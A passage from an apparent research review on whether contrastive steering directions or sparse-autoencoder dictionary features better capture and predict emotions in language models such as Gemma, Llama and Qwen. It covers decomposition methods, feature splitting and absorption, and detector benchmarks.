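Another option is to drop the encoder and keep only the decoder directions. The researcher then looks for weights $c_i$ that make

$$\Big\lVert v_e - \sum_i c_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

as small as possible while using at most $k$ features. Finding the best answer is too slow for a large dictionary, so researchers use approximate methods, which Lewis Smith explains in another part of the same update. Matching pursuit picks the decoder direction with the largest dot product with $v_e$, ignoring the sign, subtracts the matching amount, and repeats the search on what is left. Orthogonal matching pursuit also readjusts all the earlier weights after each pick. Gradient pursuit approximates that readjustment with one quick step.

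All of these can allow negative weights, but Smith's version of gradient pursuit sets them to zero to match how sparse autoencoders work. In the invented example, the two features with signed weights are absence at +3 and celebration at −2, leaving 13% of the squared length unexplained. With non-negative weights, they are absence at +3 and loneliness at +1, leaving 33% unexplained.

A contrastive direction can be a sum of very many features even when every activation behind it is sparse, so a few features may not be enough to reconstruct it. A single activation may have about a hundred active features, but an average over 1,200 stories can include thousands.

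Using more features reduces the error, but the reduction soon becomes uninformative. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that matching pursuit converges to the closest vector in the span of the whole dictionary, and for a large dictionary this is probably the original vector. A researcher should therefore report the error for each value of $k$, along with the error for a direction computed from shuffled labels.

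### When several decompositions fit

Suppose the invented dictionary also has a solemnity feature that points exactly opposite to celebration and wasn't active on any of the texts. The grief direction's third coordinate, −2, then fits equally well as −2 of celebration, +2 of solemnity, or −1 of celebration and +1 of solemnity. A method restricted to non-negative weights can only give +2 of solemnity. Encoding the texts first gives −2 of celebration because, of the two features, only celebration was active.

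Limiting the number of features can make a decomposition unique. If two different combinations of $k$ features gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ features, with nonzero weights, that adds up to zero. If no such combination exists, an exact decomposition into $k$ features is unique. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that one type of dictionary meets this condition, given certain assumptions and no noise.

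The celebration and solemnity vectors violate the condition even for $k = 1$, because they add up to zero. No dictionary can meet the condition when $2k$ is larger than the number of dimensions. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a decomposition into more than 1,792 features has no such guarantee.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the best description of a direction could depend on the activation it is added to. For example, steering toward grief might turn down a celebration feature in a story about a party, but turn on a solemnity feature in a story where the celebration feature is already off. The feature weights from the original texts would then describe how those texts differ, but not always what steering does.

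Different methods sometimes agree. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tests three of them on refusal in Phi-3 Mini. Gradient pursuit, FISTA (another approximation method), and encoding the texts first all gave the same two features. This is fairly good evidence, especially since the two approximation methods used a direction from the weights of an edited model, not from the texts. But FISTA returned exactly two features only after tuning, and the methods could disagree in many more ways on a direction with thousands of small weights.

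### Training a dictionary on differences

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the mismatch between directions and ordinary activations by training a new sparse autoencoder on activation differences. They pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtract. The autoencoder has just 16 features and no decoder constant, so each reconstructed difference is only a sum of features. They name the features by steering with them and having a language model describe what changed.

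The method was tested on medical text and on unsafe answers, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The direction for unsafe answers contained features for calling a request illegal or withholding details, which work against the behavior the direction is meant to represent. A desperation direction could plausibly contain a part for keeping calm under pressure, and this method might separate it from the rest.

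However, using this method to compare the two approaches to finding emotion is circular, because the method learns its features from the same labeled texts used to compute the contrastive direction.

### Checking a decomposition

**The error term.** If $r_e = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i$ is the rebuilt direction, its relative error is

$$\frac{\lVert v_e - r_e \rVert^2}{\lVert v_e \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert \Delta\varepsilon \rVert^2}{\lVert v_e \rVert^2}$$

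The cosine between $r_e$ and $v_e$ is also worth reporting. If $r_e$ points in exactly the same direction as $v_e$ but is half as long, the cosine is 1 and the relative error is 25%. In that case, the mixture of features is right and only their strength is too low.

A dictionary's overall quality is a poor predictor of this error. Kissane and colleagues compared their chat dictionary with one trained on general web text. The chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance on chat data, not much more than the web dictionary's 75%. But it took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to reconstruct the refusal direction better than one feature from the chat dictionary did. A dictionary might likewise reconstruct most text well and still miss much of an emotion that is rare in its training data.

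A researcher can check whether the error has a systematic part by computing $\Delta\varepsilon$ separately on two halves of the texts with different topics. The errors are mostly noise if they are nearly perpendicular, but if they point the same way, the dictionary consistently fails to capture something, which may or may not be emotional.

**Stability across dictionaries.** Ideally, a second dictionary for the same layer would give a similar decomposition. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same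 Data Learn Different Features* reports much lower stability for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, with only 30% of features shared between runs, although it studied a feedforward network inside the model and not the residual stream.

A feature that doesn't reappear in another dictionary isn't necessarily spurious. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the least stable features were individually unimportant but together spanned much the same subspace from one dictionary to the next. For example, one dictionary could divide grief into absence and widowhood, and another could divide the same subspace differently. The researcher should therefore add up the contributions $\Delta f_i\, d_i$ of all the grief-related features in each dictionary and compare the two sums. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proposes a more general method that matches whole dictionaries and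 lets one feature correspond partly to several others.

**Steering with the rebuilt direction.** Finally, the researcher can steer the model with $v_e$, $r_e$ and $\Delta\varepsilon$, all scaled to the same length. If the dictionary captures the part of $v_e$ that affects the emotion, $r_e$ should have about the same effect as $v_e$, and $\Delta\varepsilon$ should have little effect on the emotion.

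Results for the rebuilt direction vary by concept. Conmy and Nanda's rebuilt wedding direction was clearly worse than the original at medium strengths, but slightly better at low and high ones. Two features were enough to reproduce the refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini. But *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that no sparse combination of features could reproduce the effect for sycophancy in Gemma and Gemma 2.

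A rebuilt direction that steers better than the original isn't a faithful copy either. When Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a rejection feature from their unsafe direction at one layer of Qwen, the model's score for answering harmful requests rose from 0.057 to 0.352. Wang and colleagues also improved steering by removing features they considered irrelevant and adding relevant ones. If a grief direction steers better after someone removes its hospital features, the dictionary has helped to correct the direction, and the original differed to that extent from the dictionary's representation of grief.

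## Does the dictionary split one emotion into many features?

Dictionaries usually contain several features for one emotion. Even fear, the most compact emotion in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, averages about 34 features per model across all layers. These features could cover different contexts, repeat one signal, fire where a general fear feature fails to, or represent things like darkness and pursuit that together make up fear, so the count doesn't mean that a model has 34 kinds of fear.

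### Four patterns and their tests

When a broad feature splits by context, narrower features that rarely fire together replace it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the broad feature as approximately the union of narrower features that hardly overlap. For grief, these might be features for widowhood, the death of a pet and homesickness. To test for splitting, a researcher can sort grief texts by context and compare each feature's average activation across the groups. It's best to choose the contexts before looking at the features, because a reader can find a theme in almost any list of top examples.

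Redundant features repeat the same signal, so their activations rise and fall together. To test two grief features for redundancy, the correlation between their activations should be measured only on grief texts, because across all text any two grief features will correlate just because both are usually off. Redundancy within a layer depends on the sparsity penalty. If two features have the same decoder direction, a penalty on total activation is the same for one feature at strength 4 as for both at strength 2, but a penalty on the number of active features is twice as high for the pair. Close copies that fire together should therefore be rare in dictionaries trained with the second penalty, such as Gemma Scope.

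In absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a narrower one does. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for India and another for Asia except India. To test for absorption, researchers usually train a simple classifier for the concept and collect texts that it classifies correctly but on which the general feature is inactive. If another feature active on one of these texts points in a similar direction to the classifier, that feature has probably absorbed the case. For grief, the contrastive direction could serve as the classifier. Most absorption tests have used spelling, such as whether a word starts with "S", and no published study appears to have tested an emotion.

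Composition means that an emotion consists of parts that also occur without it. The grief passage in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* may be an example, since it activated features for loss, absence and memory but no grief feature. If the absence feature represents absence in general, it should also fire on a missing file or an empty parking space. The researcher can then ablate the parts separately and together to see how they combine.

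Suppose that ablating features A and B together lowers the model's score for "grief" by 3 on some text. The effects of ablating them singly could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Pattern | Ablating A | Ablating B | Ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, on a text from A's context | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Absorption, where A is narrow and B is the silent general feature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Redundancy, where either copy is enough | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 |
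| Composition, where the effects add up | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Composition, where the model needs both parts | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3 |

Ablation can't distinguish splitting from absorption, so the researcher has to check whether B fires on most other grief texts. Two copies that each supply half of the signal would also look like parts that add up. Texts without grief are more informative here, because absence and loneliness should sometimes occur separately in them.

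### Kinds of joy, disgust and sadness

The best evidence that the dictionary splits emotions by context comes from Shu and colleagues, who had selected their features by ablation. They used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups, to cluster activation patterns for joy, disgust and sadness, then read the texts that most activated each group.

In some models, joy split into social or experiential joy, such as singing in a car with loved ones, and joy at an achievement or reward, such as getting a place at university. Disgust sometimes split into bodily disgust, such as the reaction to eating a spoiled pistachio, and moral or social disgust, such as the reaction to a fellow soldier's cruelty. Larger models had finer subtypes of disgust. Sadness mostly kept one core theme, loss, which included absence, separation and bereavement.

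The groups fit their names only loosely. Winning a race after weeks of training is a top example of "experiential" joy in Gemma 2 2B, and someone spitting on the street is a top example of "moral or social" disgust. K-means also returns as many groups as the user specifies, whether or not the data divide that way. Shu and colleagues ablated features by emotion and layer, but not by subtype, so we don't know whether removing the achievement features would mainly affect the model's answers about achievements.

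Counting features is not enough to tell whether an emotion is split into distinct kinds. Sadness had about 56 features on average, the same as joy, but much less sign of distinct kinds.

### Concentrated fear and diffuse disgust

Shu and colleagues call an emotion concentrated if it has few features with strong individual effects. By this measure, fear is the most concentrated emotion, followed by surprise, and disgust is the most diffuse. Each effect in this table is the average change in the model's score for the emotion word from ablating one feature. The last two columns give the number of features and the effect for one model with the "big" (less sparse) and "small" (sparser) dictionaries.

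| Emotion | Average number of features | Average effect per feature | Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned, "big" | Same model, "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 | 103 features, 0.20 | 20 features, 2.07 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 | 74 features, 0.46 | 23 features, 2.00 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 | 75 features, 0.34 | 26 features, 1.10 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 | 135 features, 0.22 | 34 features, 0.90 |
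| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 | 98 features, 0.24 | 26 features, 1.03 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 | 112 features, 0.29 | 34 features, 0.66 |

Disgust seems to be weaker overall than fear, as well as split into more features. Multiplying the averages gives a total effect of about 35 for fear and 20 for disgust. If the only difference were that disgust was split into more features with smaller effects, the totals would be similar. The comparison is rough because the effects of single ablations needn't add up.

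The choice of dictionary changes the ranking of the emotions as well as the feature counts. With the "small" setting, fear has the fewest features and the strongest effects. With "big", fear has almost as many features as disgust, and its average effect is the weakest of the six. The concentration of fear in a few strong features therefore depends at least partly on the dictionary, though it holds in most of the other settings, including both Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

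These counts also span many layers, so they count some of the same signal repeatedly. Shu and colleagues ablated an emotion's features at one layer, then restored its features at the next selected layer to their normal activations. On average, this recovered 91% of the lost score for fear and 65% for disgust. Later features therefore carry much of the same signal as earlier ones.

### Features that emotions share

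An emotion's features don't all belong to it alone. Shu and colleagues measured the overlap between emotions with the Jaccard index, the number of features two sets share divided by the number in either set:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Anger and disgust overlapped most, with an average index of 0.12. The index was 0.19 in Gemma 2 2B and averaged 0.065 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. Surprise and joy had an average index of 0.05.

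When one set is much larger than the other, the index can be low even if they share much of the smaller set. Gemma 2 2B has 13 anger features and 38 disgust features. If the index covers all layers together, 0.19 means that the two sets share about eight features, more than half of the anger features but only about a fifth of the disgust features.

Features that aren't shared between emotions can still activate together. Across texts, the average activation of the disgust features correlated at 0.48 with that of the anger features, and joy and surprise correlated at 0.30. When Shu and colleagues copied disgust activations into texts about other emotions, the model's answer often became anger. Part of this overlap may come from the texts, since one labeled as disgust can easily include anger too.

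The way a researcher selects features can also remove overlap between emotions. If they keep only features that are active for a single emotion, the sets for different emotions share no features, so their cosine similarity is exactly zero however similar the emotions are in the model. An informal analysis of Gemma 3 1B reported this zero as evidence that twelve emotions separate perfectly. Before the filtering, the cosines between the emotions' full activation patterns were all about 0.95 or higher. To test for separation, one would have to select the features on one set of texts and measure their overlap on another.

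### Emotions that need several features at once

Presa and de Oliveira found many single features that promote an emotion's words, such as "boring" and "bored", and also make the model write with that emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, calmness had three such features, and boredom, excitement and confusion had two each. They interpret an emotion's features as representing different sides of it. For example, one excitement feature seems to concern anticipation. But two nearly identical features would also both produce excited text when used for steering, so these results don't show whether the emotion is split or the features are redundant. Correlating the features' activations on excited texts would help.

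Joy in Llama looked more like a combination of distinct features. Presa and de Oliveira steered with an excitement feature together with a feature that gives the text a reverent, grateful tone. Five language models read three of the resulting texts each, and all 15 judgments identified joy. At the same strengths, the excitement feature alone produced excitement, and the other feature alone produced only the tone.

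The combination for adoration used three features: one for romance, one for a reverent tone, and one that makes the model show feelings through physical detail instead of naming them. With all three, adoration was detected in 12 of 15 judgments, and joy was also detected in 3. Without the third feature, adoration was still detected in 12, but joy was detected in 8.

Other results in the study suggest that this depends partly on the dictionary and on how the judges were questioned. In Gemma 2 9B, a single feature produced joy in 10 of 12 judgments, and Llama-style combinations failed on the harder emotions, usually because steering with several features at once made the text incoherent. Even in Llama, single features could produce joy when the judges had to choose one emotion from a list of 15. Under that test, a feature for an autobiographical voice also produced adoration by itself. Each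 winning combination was the best of five that Presa and de Oliveira tried.

The experiment shows that adding these features together is enough to produce joyful text, but not that Llama normally represents joy this way. If Llama does, both features should be active on ordinary joyful texts, and ablating them should make the model less likely to continue those texts joyfully.

The Gemma joy feature was also the best candidate for adoration, with 6 of 12 judgments, so a dictionary can merge emotions as well as split them.

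### Why training favors narrow features

Training can split grief even if the model has a good general representation of it. Suppose every text about widowhood is also about grief and has the activation $g + w$, where $g$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. With one feature for each direction, both must be on at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. But if the widowhood feature's decoder direction is $g + w$, that feature can reconstruct the activation exactly by itself. Its decoder direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only 1.41 to the penalty used by Templeton and colleagues. The grief feature can then stay off, which is called absorption. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version where decoder length doesn't count, so the penalty on these texts falls from 2 to 1.

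*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows more generally that an optimal dictionary never has a feature that turns on only while another is active. It therefore can't have a widowhood feature alongside a grief feature that covers widowhood. It can either split grief completely or keep a general grief feature that leaves out the kinds of grief with their own features. Dorrell sees absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general feature becomes "none of the other categories".

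The proof concerns an idealized dictionary with a penalty on total activation, but a real one behaved similarly. Among about 3,700 features in a GPT-2 small dictionary, Dorrell found no pair that broke the rule on text like the dictionary's training data, though some pairs broke it on French and German text and on code. If emotional stories differ enough from a dictionary's training text, they might also activate a general feature and a narrow one together.

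Splitting shows up in the decoder directions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a dictionary has features for commas and periods but none for punctuation, each narrow feature's decoder direction includes the punctuation direction. Suppose grief splits into ten features, each the sum of a shared direction $g$ and a part of its own, where the parts are as long as $g$ and perpendicular to it and to each other. Any two of these features would have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and a contrastive direction averaged over all ten contexts would have a cosine of 0.74 with each feature. If grief were instead a sum of ten equally long perpendicular parts with no shared direction, the contrastive direction's cosine with each part would be 0.32.

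Cosines could therefore help a researcher distinguish splitting from composition, but only if the shared part is large enough. If each feature's own part were three times as long as $g$, the cosine between a feature and the contrastive direction would fall to 0.44, and the cosine between two features would be 0.1.

### Sparsity, width and nested dictionaries

A stronger sparsity penalty can either merge features or split them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared feature is cheaper than several narrow ones. Suppose $k$ narrow features are active together, and each adds a detail of size $\alpha$ to what they share. If every active feature incurs a penalty $\lambda$, separate features cost $k\lambda$. One shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus the error from leaving out the details, $k\alpha^2$. The shared feature is cheaper when

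$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three features active together and details of size 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In synthetic data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. (Zhang and colleagues call this merging "absorption", which differs from the meaning used here.)

If only one narrow feature is active at a time, separate features add $\lambda$ to the loss and the shared one adds $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so sharing never lowers the loss. This suggests that stronger sparsity merges aspects of grief that occur in the same passage, such as absence and loneliness, but not contexts that seldom occur together, such as widowhood and homesickness. Merging might partly explain why Shu and colleagues found fewer and stronger features with the sparser setting. This account would also fit the spelling results that Shi and colleagues review, where absorption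 became more common with greater sparsity, because a token is only one word at a time and features for different words are therefore not active together.

Dictionary width has a more predictable effect. A dictionary with too few features tends to merge concepts that often occur together, while a wider one can separate them and then split them further. Bussmann and colleagues saw this in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. They also cite a finding that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts.

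Features may keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider, with no natural stopping point. Dorrell shows that a wide enough optimal dictionary can give every data point its own feature, although points along the same ray can share one and points close enough to the dictionary's constant vector need none. The number of grief features at a single width is therefore a poor estimate of how many kinds of grief the model distinguishes.

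One way to keep general features is to change the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, which add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert h - \hat h_{m} \rVert^2 + \text{an auxiliary term}$$

Here $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only, and $M$ is a list of increasing sizes. A separate rule limits how many features are active. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without later features. If it contains a grief feature, turning that feature off on widowhood texts would make the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse, even if a later feature could supply the missing part.

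In Gemma 2 2B, this method reduced absorption and made the decoder directions more distinct, with slightly worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that it doesn't identify which narrow features belong to which general one. A general grief feature in such a dictionary would also be weaker evidence than it might seem, because the training objective encourages general features whether or not the model uses them.

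### Does the model use the distinctions?

Some splits plausibly reflect real distinctions in the model. Joy divided along similar lines in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, even though the models and dictionaries came from different developers. Wider dictionaries also capture information that narrower ones miss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding all the features unlike any already in the smaller dictionary lowered its reconstruction error by about 10%.

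But a good reconstruction doesn't require the model to use each feature separately. Shi and colleagues also describe a test on synthetic data with two true features in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. The same researchers found that in GPT-2 small, at least ten features together represented a position that had only two possible values. These features fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the features had distinct roles.

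Sensible subtypes of an emotion are also weaker evidence than they seem that the model itself separates them. University acceptances and trips to the beach involve different words and situations, so their activations will differ even if the model represents the joy in them identically. A sparsity penalty favors features that capture these differences. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the related point that the general category may be what affects the model's behavior, even when the dictionary has only the narrow ones.

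The two explanations are compatible. The sparsity penalty probably accounts for much of the splitting, while the activations determine where the splits fall. To show that the model uses the difference between social and achievement joy, someone would have to find a behavior that depends on it. For example, ablating the achievement-joy features might stop the model from congratulating a user but leave its replies about family reunions unchanged. Without such a result, it seems safer to treat an emotion's features as a group when comparing them with a contrastive direction.

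### A width sweep on one emotion

Counting grief features at several dictionary widths would give much better evidence than another count at one width. A researcher could train dictionaries with perhaps 4,000, 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features at one layer, using the same training text and the same average number of active features. Each width should have at least two training runs. The test set could include texts from ten contexts of grief and texts that describe the same situations without grief, such as one about a cheerful widow or a traveler who doesn't miss home.

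If the model distinguishes a limited number of kinds of grief, the number of grief features should level off as the dictionary gets wider. Separate training runs should also divide the texts similarly, and ablating different grief features should change the model's writing in different ways.

If the sparsity penalty causes most of the splits, the number of features for an emotion should keep rising as the dictionary gets wider, and the boundaries between them should change from one training run to another. Each feature should also have a smaller effect or apply to fewer texts. The effect of ablating the whole group, and the group's combined contribution to the contrastive direction, should stay about the same at every width.

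If the dictionary represents grief by composition, features for absence and loneliness would remain active on the texts without grief, and wider dictionaries might split those features too. If absorption occurs, a general grief feature would fail to activate in more contexts as the dictionary widens, while the contrastive direction would still detect grief in them. The sweep could easily show a mixture, such as a few stable kinds of grief that break into arbitrary pieces in the widest dictionaries.

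## Which representation predicts emotional behaviour better?

No published study appears to have used contrastive directions and dictionary features to predict the same emotional behavior from the same labeled examples. The best evidence comes from studies of other concepts, where a contrastive direction slightly outperforms a single dictionary feature chosen using labels and greatly outperforms one chosen by its description.

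The answer may also depend on which behaviour we want to predict. We might use a representation to identify the emotion a text expresses, to predict the tone of the model's next reply, or to predict which of two tasks the model will choose. A good reply to a panicked user is usually calm, so a representation that detects the user's panic perfectly could still predict the reply's tone poorly.

### What contrastive directions predict

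Contrastive directions are fairly good at recognizing the emotion in a text. In Qwen2.5, the cleaned directions ranked a Reddit comment with the emotion above one without it about 88% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues found evidence that the readings depend on meaning as well as vocabulary. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message about a couple's anniversary party. One said things had been "really good" lately and the other said "really hard", but the sentences about the party were identical. Early layers gave similar "happy" readings on the identical sentences. In late layers, the readings differed even on these sentences, and they differed strongly at the last token before the reply.

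Sofroniew and colleagues tested how well readings taken before a reply predict its tone, using eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the likely tone of the reply. In one, the user dismisses weeks of chest pain. Claude wrote the first 20 tokens of each reply. Readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

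The colon is evidently the better place to measure. But the "tone" of the reply was measured with the same directions, so the correlation shows only that readings at one token carry over to later tokens. It doesn't show that a person would hear that tone in the reply. Eight prompts is also a small sample.

To study choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had Claude choose between the activities in each pair and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then asked Claude in a separate prompt how it would feel about each activity, and took readings on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

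These two correlations are among the strongest of 171, but luck can't explain them. With 64 activities, the largest of 171 unrelated correlations would be only about 0.35. A bigger concern is that the activities differ so much in pleasantness. A simple sentiment classifier might also rank fraud below being trusted, so a more informative test would be whether the readings predict Claude's choices between two equally wholesome activities.

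The relationship may differ in other models. According to Peiris, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the readings reflect engagement more than pleasure.

### What dictionary features predict

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* uses dictionary features to predict how people rate the valence and arousal of single words. The ratings come from large surveys covering 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. The researchers recorded each word's feature activations in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, then trained a predictor made of many small decision trees on some of the words and tested it on the rest.

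The features that belong to both the English and the Chinese emotion space predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and significantly better than the features that belong to neither. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less well.

So the emotion features contain most of the dictionary's information about these ratings, but the comparison favors them. Layer 9 of Gemma has 5,662 shared features, over a third of the dictionary, and each is active on at least one of the words that define the space. Many of the remaining features may rarely be active on any single word, emotional or not. A random set of equally active features would have been a better control. The study also has no predictor based on the raw activations, so we can't tell whether the dictionary helped.

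The same study tested whether a classifier could tell which of the 26 emotions a word belongs to, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time. For English, accuracy was 68% at layer 9 of Gemma with the narrower dictionary, and between 34% and 66% for the other layers and dictionaries. The wider dictionary did worse in all six English comparisons. Feature splitting could explain this, since related words share fewer features when each feature is narrower. The accuracies may be too high if the classified words are the ones that define the emotion space, because the researchers had already picked those words for having feature activations similar to those of the emotion's name.

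### Why these numbers can't be ranked

The 0.71 for "blissful" and the 68% accuracy come from different models, measure different things, and concern different outcomes. Even if both were correlations, they would be hard to compare, because the decision trees learned from thousands of rated words how to combine thousands of features, while nobody fitted the "blissful" direction to Claude's preferences. Fitting gives the dictionary an advantage unrelated to how well it represents emotion.

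A correlation also depends on how varied the test items are. Suppose that an activity's Elo score is a multiple of its "blissful" reading plus unrelated noise. If $S$ is the variance due to the reading and $N$ is the variance of the noise, then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N}}$$

A correlation of 0.71 means that $S$ and $N$ are about equal. Repeating the experiment with activities whose readings varied half as much would reduce $S$ to a quarter and the correlation to about 0.45, even with the same direction and model.

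An autoencoder computes its feature activations from the residual stream, so they can't contain information that the residual stream lacks, and they usually lose some. With unlimited labeled data, the best detector based on raw activations would therefore do at least as well as the best one based on features. Features may do better when labeled data is limited. If one feature already stands for grief, a researcher needs only a few labeled texts to find it, whereas a classifier on raw activations has to learn thousands of weights.

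### Dense and dictionary-based detectors on other concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features with dense detectors, which use the whole activation, as a contrastive direction does. It tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense. For sadness, such a text might use "blue" to mean the color.

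Each detector had 144 training texts per concept. The scores are average AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What the labels were for | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | computing the direction | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier on activations | learning the weights | 0.940 |
| One dictionary feature, chosen with labels | choosing the feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | learning the weights | 0.914 |
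| One dictionary feature, chosen by its description | nothing | 0.695 |

The last feature did badly mostly because of how the researchers chose it. Using labels to choose a feature closed about 90% of the gap to the difference of means. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the poor result to the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts. That could make the problem worse for emotions.

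A word-count classifier with no access to Gemma's internals did almost as well as the well-chosen feature, presumably because GPT-4o-mini used predictable vocabulary. This casts doubt on the test itself. Stories that a language model writes about grief could easily have the same problem.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders help when data are scarce. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognizing happiness in tweets. For each task, they found the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They also trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

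Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a classifier for each task, because when many classifiers are tried, some will get the best test score by luck. They did this once with dictionary-based classifiers available and once without. With plenty of data, they chose a dictionary-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when none were available. Dictionary features didn't help on average with small training sets or rare classes either. They also had no advantage in a direct comparison on mislabeled training data.

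Sparse-autoencoder features did worse when the context changed. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Across the eight tasks they tried with this kind of shift, a classifier on the raw activations often did better.

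Most of these tests used only the last token of each text, which may miss features that activate briefly in the middle. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest activation over the whole text, dictionary-based classifiers beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But when the baseline also combined information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%, so the extra tokens probably helped more than the dictionary did.

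Sparse-autoencoder features make it easier to see what a detector relies on. In a task to distinguish human from AI writing, a feature that fires mostly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. A researcher might find in the same way that a grief detector relies on mentions of hospitals in the stories. Dense classifiers can reveal such problems too. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran one on millions of tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

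### Work from 2026

Newer work suggests that some of the dictionary's failures come from how researchers train it or choose its features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study the very large values that many models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they examine, these values make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

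Different training runs rebuild this dominant direction from different features. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The share of variance explained can also be a misleading measure of a dictionary's quality. The Qwen2.5 7B dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features that recurred across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

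This is probably the same kind of component that obscured the raw emotion directions in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. A test that compares raw directions with a corrected dictionary, or cleaned directions with an ordinary dictionary, would mostly measure the effect of the clean-up. Gemma 2 is a safer choice, since 87% of the most important features recurred in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model. Delisle and Tan rank features by general damage to predictions, so a procedure that keeps only emotion-specific features may avoid much of the problem anyway.

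Jørgensen and Hansen's partial rebuttal of *AxBench* is about steering, but they choose features by how well the features detect labeled topics. They measure the fraction of a text's tokens on which a feature is active, and look for a feature with few false alarms and few misses. They suggest that a feature with few false alarms but many misses probably represents a subcategory.

### What carries over to emotion

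Splitting an emotion across features has a predictable effect on a single feature's score. Suppose a feature is on for a fraction $p$ of the texts with grief and a fraction $q$ of the texts without it, and we record only whether it is on. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

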